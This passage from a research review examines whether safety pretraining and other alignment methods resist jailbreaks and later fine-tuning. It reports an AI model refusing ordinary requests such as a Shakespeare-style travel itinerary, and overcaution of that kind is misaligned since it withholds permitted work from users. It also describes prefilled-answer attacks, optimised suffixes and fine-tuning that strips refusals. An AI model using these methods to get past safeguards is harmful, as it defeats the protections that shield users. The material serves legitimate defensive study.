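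A single experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train three copies of one base model, each on the same amount of a different kind of text: documents explaining a spec, OpenAI's scenarios, or ordinary web pages. They would then train each copy further in two separate runs, one using only maths, code and reasoning data, and the other replacing some of that data with examples and rewards that follow the spec. They would run both companies' tests on all six resulting models at several points during training. Repeating part of the experiment with a tenth of the documents would show whether quantity matters.

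If only the spec documents still had an effect after the reasoning training, the documents' content would explain the disagreement. If both kinds of document worked with the spec-following examples and neither worked without them, the later training would explain it. If the same models scored better on Anthropic's tests but not on OpenAI's, the companies' tests would be measuring different things. The experiment would need several training runs for each condition and at least some scenarios newer than the base model's training data.

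## Do these methods resist jailbreaks and later fine-tuning better?

The blackmail scenarios and chat evaluations mostly test how a model behaves when nobody is attacking or retraining it. Papers on safety pretraining often claim more, that their models are robust or deeply aligned. Those words can refer to three separate properties: refusing ordinary harmful requests, resisting an attacker who adapts to the model, and staying safe after further training. A model can have one of these without the others. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave the same 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, under different conditions:

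| Condition | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1.5% |
| Requests plus text optimised against the model | 36.5% |
| Plain requests, after fine-tuning on summaries of conversations | 23.4% |

The best evidence for safety pretraining comes from tests of how models behave after further training. Its advantage against attackers is less certain, and there are hardly any comparable results for self-aligned models.

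### Refusals that go only a few words deep

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues suspected that safety training had changed little beyond such openings. To measure this, they had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each request. They then fed each answer, token by token, to the chat model and to the base model it came from. At each position $t$, they measured how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token were:

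$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The gap between the chat and base models was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, for both Llama and Google's Gemma. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

Simple arithmetic shows why ordinary tests miss this. The probability of a harmful answer $y$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

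$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_{>1} \mid x, y_1).$$

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and, having started, completes it with probability 0.9. Safety training could reduce the first probability to 0.001 and leave the second unchanged. The model would then answer fewer than one harmful request in a thousand, but an attacker who got it past the first word would still succeed 90% of the time.

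Starting an answer with a refusal prevents most harmful answers, even in a model with no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary text, people who open like that rarely go on to help, so post-training can make a model look safe just by making that opening likely.

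Neither of the usual training stages, SFT and RLHF, discourages this shortcut. People who write SFT examples don't start a harmful answer and then stop halfway. In RLHF, the reward model scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, it has hardly any harmful continuations to penalise. In Constitutional AI's supervised stage, researchers delete the original harmful answer before training, so the model also gets no practice in stopping partway.

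Qi and colleagues gave the chat model that practice by fine-tuning it on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its helpfulness. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 2.8%, down from 42.1%. Attacks with optimised prompts are a more informative test because they resemble the training less. Their success rate on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

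Later work suggests that particular training choices cause this shallowness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and the difference persisted far into the response. Models trained in stages were also better at resisting attacks that supplied the start of an answer.

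*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model may recognise harm but not act on it. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into partly written answers, then read the model's internal activity at that point. This activity clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the difference grew clearer as the answers got longer. The shallow part of alignment may therefore be the link between recognising harm and stopping.

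### How harmless training erodes refusals

The opening tokens also help explain why fine-tuning can undo safety training so fast. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful examples, the largest updates came from the first few tokens, where the model's predictions differed most from the new data. Harmless data can have a similar effect, but the damage varied a great deal:

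| Harmless fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers, Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| GSM8K school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Gemma's safety barely changed, and fine-tuning on mathematics reduced Llama's only slightly. The main studies of safety pretraining use GSM8K, a set of maths problems, as their only harmless fine-tuning dataset, so a model that stays safe in those tests might not stay safe after learning to summarise conversations.

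*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) links the loss of safety to how similar the original safety data is to the fine-tuning data. It suggests that companies offering fine-tuning measure this similarity and choose a model whose safety is less likely to be weakened by fine-tuning on a given task.

Qi and colleagues also tested a fine-tuning method that limits how much the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a response can change. It kept Llama's rate of harmful answers at 3.2% or lower on all three harmless datasets, which supports their explanation. Performance was only slightly worse on two of the tasks, but Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method protects a model only if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it.

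### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a model trained on a large dataset and a small one will, if later altered, retain more of what it learned from the large one, a tendency they call elasticity. Models see far more data in pretraining than in alignment, so further training should damage alignment first.

Their theory treats a language model as a compression program, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. From this they derive that a small amount of new data pushes the model away from each earlier dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

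$$|\mathcal{D}_i|\;\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{model}}\,\|\,P_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big) \approx \text{constant}.$$

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. If one is 1,000 times stiffer than the other, a pull that stretches the soft spring by 10 centimetres stretches the stiff one by 0.1 millimetres.

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, later fine-tuning that moves the model 0.0003 units away from its pretraining data moves it 0.3 units away from its alignment data. With ten times as much alignment data, it would move only 0.03 units away from the alignment data. This is an argument for putting safety data into pretraining, where there is room for much more of it.

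The derivation needs strong assumptions. The datasets must be separate, and their probabilities must follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common patterns and a long tail of rare ones. Ji and colleagues name this as the theory's main limitation. The new dataset must also be much smaller than the alignment data. More importantly, the theorem treats the model as learning from all the data at once, while real models learn in stages. The formula omits the order of training and the size of the updates, both of which affect what a model forgets.

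Ji and colleagues' experiments come closer to real training. In one, they saved three snapshots of each model during SFT and collected each snapshot's answers. Across three models and three datasets, training a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than training the earlier snapshot on the later one's. They conclude that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it forward. However, some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and earlier snapshots may write answers that are easier to predict.

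In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was faster in larger Qwen models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

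These results fit the idea of a model springing back but fit the formula less well, since the effect of a larger set of safe answers should have been harder to undo. The later training also deliberately taught the opposite behaviour, so the experiment is weak evidence about later training on harmless data.

Later evidence is mixed. The small models in *Safety Pretraining* returned most of the way to their earlier rates of harmful answers after mathematics training. But Tice and colleagues' models did not drift back during later training, and neither did Gemma in Qi and colleagues' tests. Elasticity can occur, but the concept doesn't yet predict when it will.

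### When should safety data enter pretraining?

If models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, the obvious remedy is to pretrain them only on safe text. Sam and colleagues tested this and several alternatives on 1.7-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on 600 billion tokens. Every model began with text scored as safe. The researchers introduced the measures from *Safety Pretraining*, such as rewritten harmful text and refusal dialogues, after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. They trained one set of models with harmfulness tags and another without.

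The paper presents attack success rates in charts, without exact figures. They rank the starting points as follows:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model completing harmful text | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| The same requests after training on GSM8K | 20% | 0% |
| Optimised adversarial suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

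The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding. So even if the elasticity argument is right that fine-tuned models tend to revert to their pretrained behavior, a model pretrained with filtering alone would revert to behavior that is not very safe.

Delaying the safety material often worked best with ordinary decoding. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language from safe text first. The delayed models also saw less safety material, because the mixture containing it covered all 600 billion tokens for the earliest start but only 240 billion for the latest. Seeing more of it therefore can't explain why they did better. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of starting later from the effect of seeing less, which would require giving two models equal amounts at different times.

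After the mathematics training, the advantage shifted towards earlier starts. Starting at 20% worked best, and starting at 0% also did well. The safety measure that looks best at the end of training may therefore not remain the best after further training.

SafeBeam, the decoding method that drops partial answers likely to precede a harmfulness tag, worked better with an immediate start in three of the four tests, which makes sense because it depends on how well the model has learned the tag. Simple classifiers were also slightly better at telling safe from unsafe text when they used the internal activity of models that had started early, especially those with tags. These differences were only a few hundredths on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

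The adversarial suffixes come closest to an adaptive attack here, because the researchers ran an automated search for them against each model separately. Starting earlier or later made no noticeable difference with ordinary decoding, so the study gives no reason to think that timing alone protects a model from a determined attacker. The delayed models did much better with SafeBeam, but the researchers searched only for suffixes that produced an agreeable opening, not ones that could defeat SafeBeam, so an attacker who knew about SafeBeam might succeed more often.

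Starting early had little cost in helpfulness. With ordinary decoding, models that started at 0% or 20% answered slightly more harmless requests. With SafeBeam, early starts led to slightly more refusals, though the answers that remained were more helpful. General ability also favoured an early start:

| Start of safety measures | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
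| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

The drop on TriviaQA probably reflects facts that appear in the rewritten text but not in the safe text.

Starting at around 20% is reasonable based on these results, but the evidence is limited. Each pretraining run took about a week on 32 high-end processors. The error bars cover only repeated sampling from the finished models, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

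### The same tests on different models

The studies so far compare variants of one method. To find out whether safety pretraining beats conventional training, researchers need to give both kinds of model the same post-training and the same tests.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of further training on SafeLM, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*, and SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size and design. Both received identical safety post-training and were then fine-tuned on GSM8K. SafeLM stayed largely safe, while SmolLM2's average attack success rate rose by 11.58 percentage points. This result, from a different team, supports Maini and colleagues' main finding.

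The effect was much smaller than in the original study, where the standard model's rate rose by about 37 points. Hugging Face pretrained SmolLM2 on about 11 trillion tokens, compared with 600 billion for the standard model in *Safety Pretraining*. If elasticity held, more pretraining should lead to more erosion, but here there was less. Other differences between the two studies could explain this.

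Shang and colleagues also found that SafeLM was much less capable, averaging 27.42% on three tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. They attribute this to safety pretraining, but the difference in pretraining data is a more likely cause. When Maini and colleagues trained models with and without safety pretraining on equal amounts of text, the models had almost the same general ability.

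They then used SafeLM to teach SmolLM2, correcting SmolLM2's responses to safety prompts token by token with SafeLM's predictions, as in the newer form of context distillation. After this and the usual post-training, fine-tuning on GSM8K raised SmolLM2's attack success rate by only 5.00 points, and its average ability score was 48.20%. The method also improved Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A model may therefore be able to acquire some of this durability after pretraining, if a suitably pretrained teacher is available.

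Li, Tang and colleagues tested a wider range of threats in their paper on Safety Reflection Pretraining, which trains a model to write a safety verdict after each passage. They compared this model with SafeLM and a standard model given ordinary safety fine-tuning. The three performed similarly on direct requests, but the standard model and SafeLM often gave harmful answers when an attacker supplied the start of an answer or optimised the prompt.

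The verdicts could have helped because of pretraining or because of fine-tuning, so the researchers also trained models that learned them at only one stage:

| Where the model learned to write verdicts | Attacker starts the answer | Optimised prompts, AdvBench | Optimised prompts, DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
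| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Pretraining on verdicts helped only when fine-tuning used them too. Fine-tuning alone provided most of the protection, and pretraining added a smaller improvement. Comparing only the first and last rows would greatly overstate the effect of pretraining.

The results here also depend on the measure. On DirectHarm4, the standard model failed to refuse 89.9% of the time but complied only 21.2% of the time, because many of its answers neither refused nor helped. The attack was a standard one that tries to make the model begin its answer agreeably. A fully adaptive attacker would instead try to make the model write a false verdict or none at all.

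Safety Reflection Pretraining could protect a model behind a company's fine-tuning service, but it gives little protection against someone who downloads the model and deliberately trains it to give harmful answers. When a provider mixed a few of the original safety examples into the new data and made the model begin its answers with a verdict, 0% of its answers were harmful after mathematics training and 7% after training on harmful examples. Without those two precautions, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. After training on harmful examples, the rates for the standard model and SafeLM both exceeded 75%, and the rate for SafeLM with SafeBeam still exceeded 60%.

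The comparison with SafeLM is imperfect because SafeLM had about six times as much pretraining and different fine-tuning. It also refused too often. It declined to write an itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, calling this culturally inappropriate, and would not help with an advertisement for nappies. It scored 13.1% on following precise instructions, compared with 27.4% for the standard model and 28.1% for the model with verdicts. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem in their own test.

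### What nobody has compared

There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that runs the same attacks on a self-aligned model, a pretraining-aligned model and an RLHF model all built from the same base model. The standard models in both comparisons above had supervised safety fine-tuning, so the evidence for safety pretraining doesn't show an advantage over RLHF. Korbak and colleagues attacked base models, and OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, which differ in more than their safety training, so neither result can substitute for such a study.

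The closest result for self-alignment comes from a side project in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a study of research ideas proposed by people and by language models. The project used 8,000 jailbreak prompts to test a baseline Mistral model and two versions trained with Constitutional AI. The baseline gave unsafe answers to 68% of the prompts, compared with 53% for the version based on Anthropic's principles and 27% for the version meant to imitate the style of xAI's Grok.

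Neither constitution-trained model refused any of the prompts, so refusals do not explain their safer answers. The gap between those two models was larger than the gap between the baseline and the Anthropic version, which suggests that the choice of principles and training data matters at least as much as the use of a constitution. The project did not include a model trained on human labels for the same purpose or test whether any of the models stayed safe after further training.
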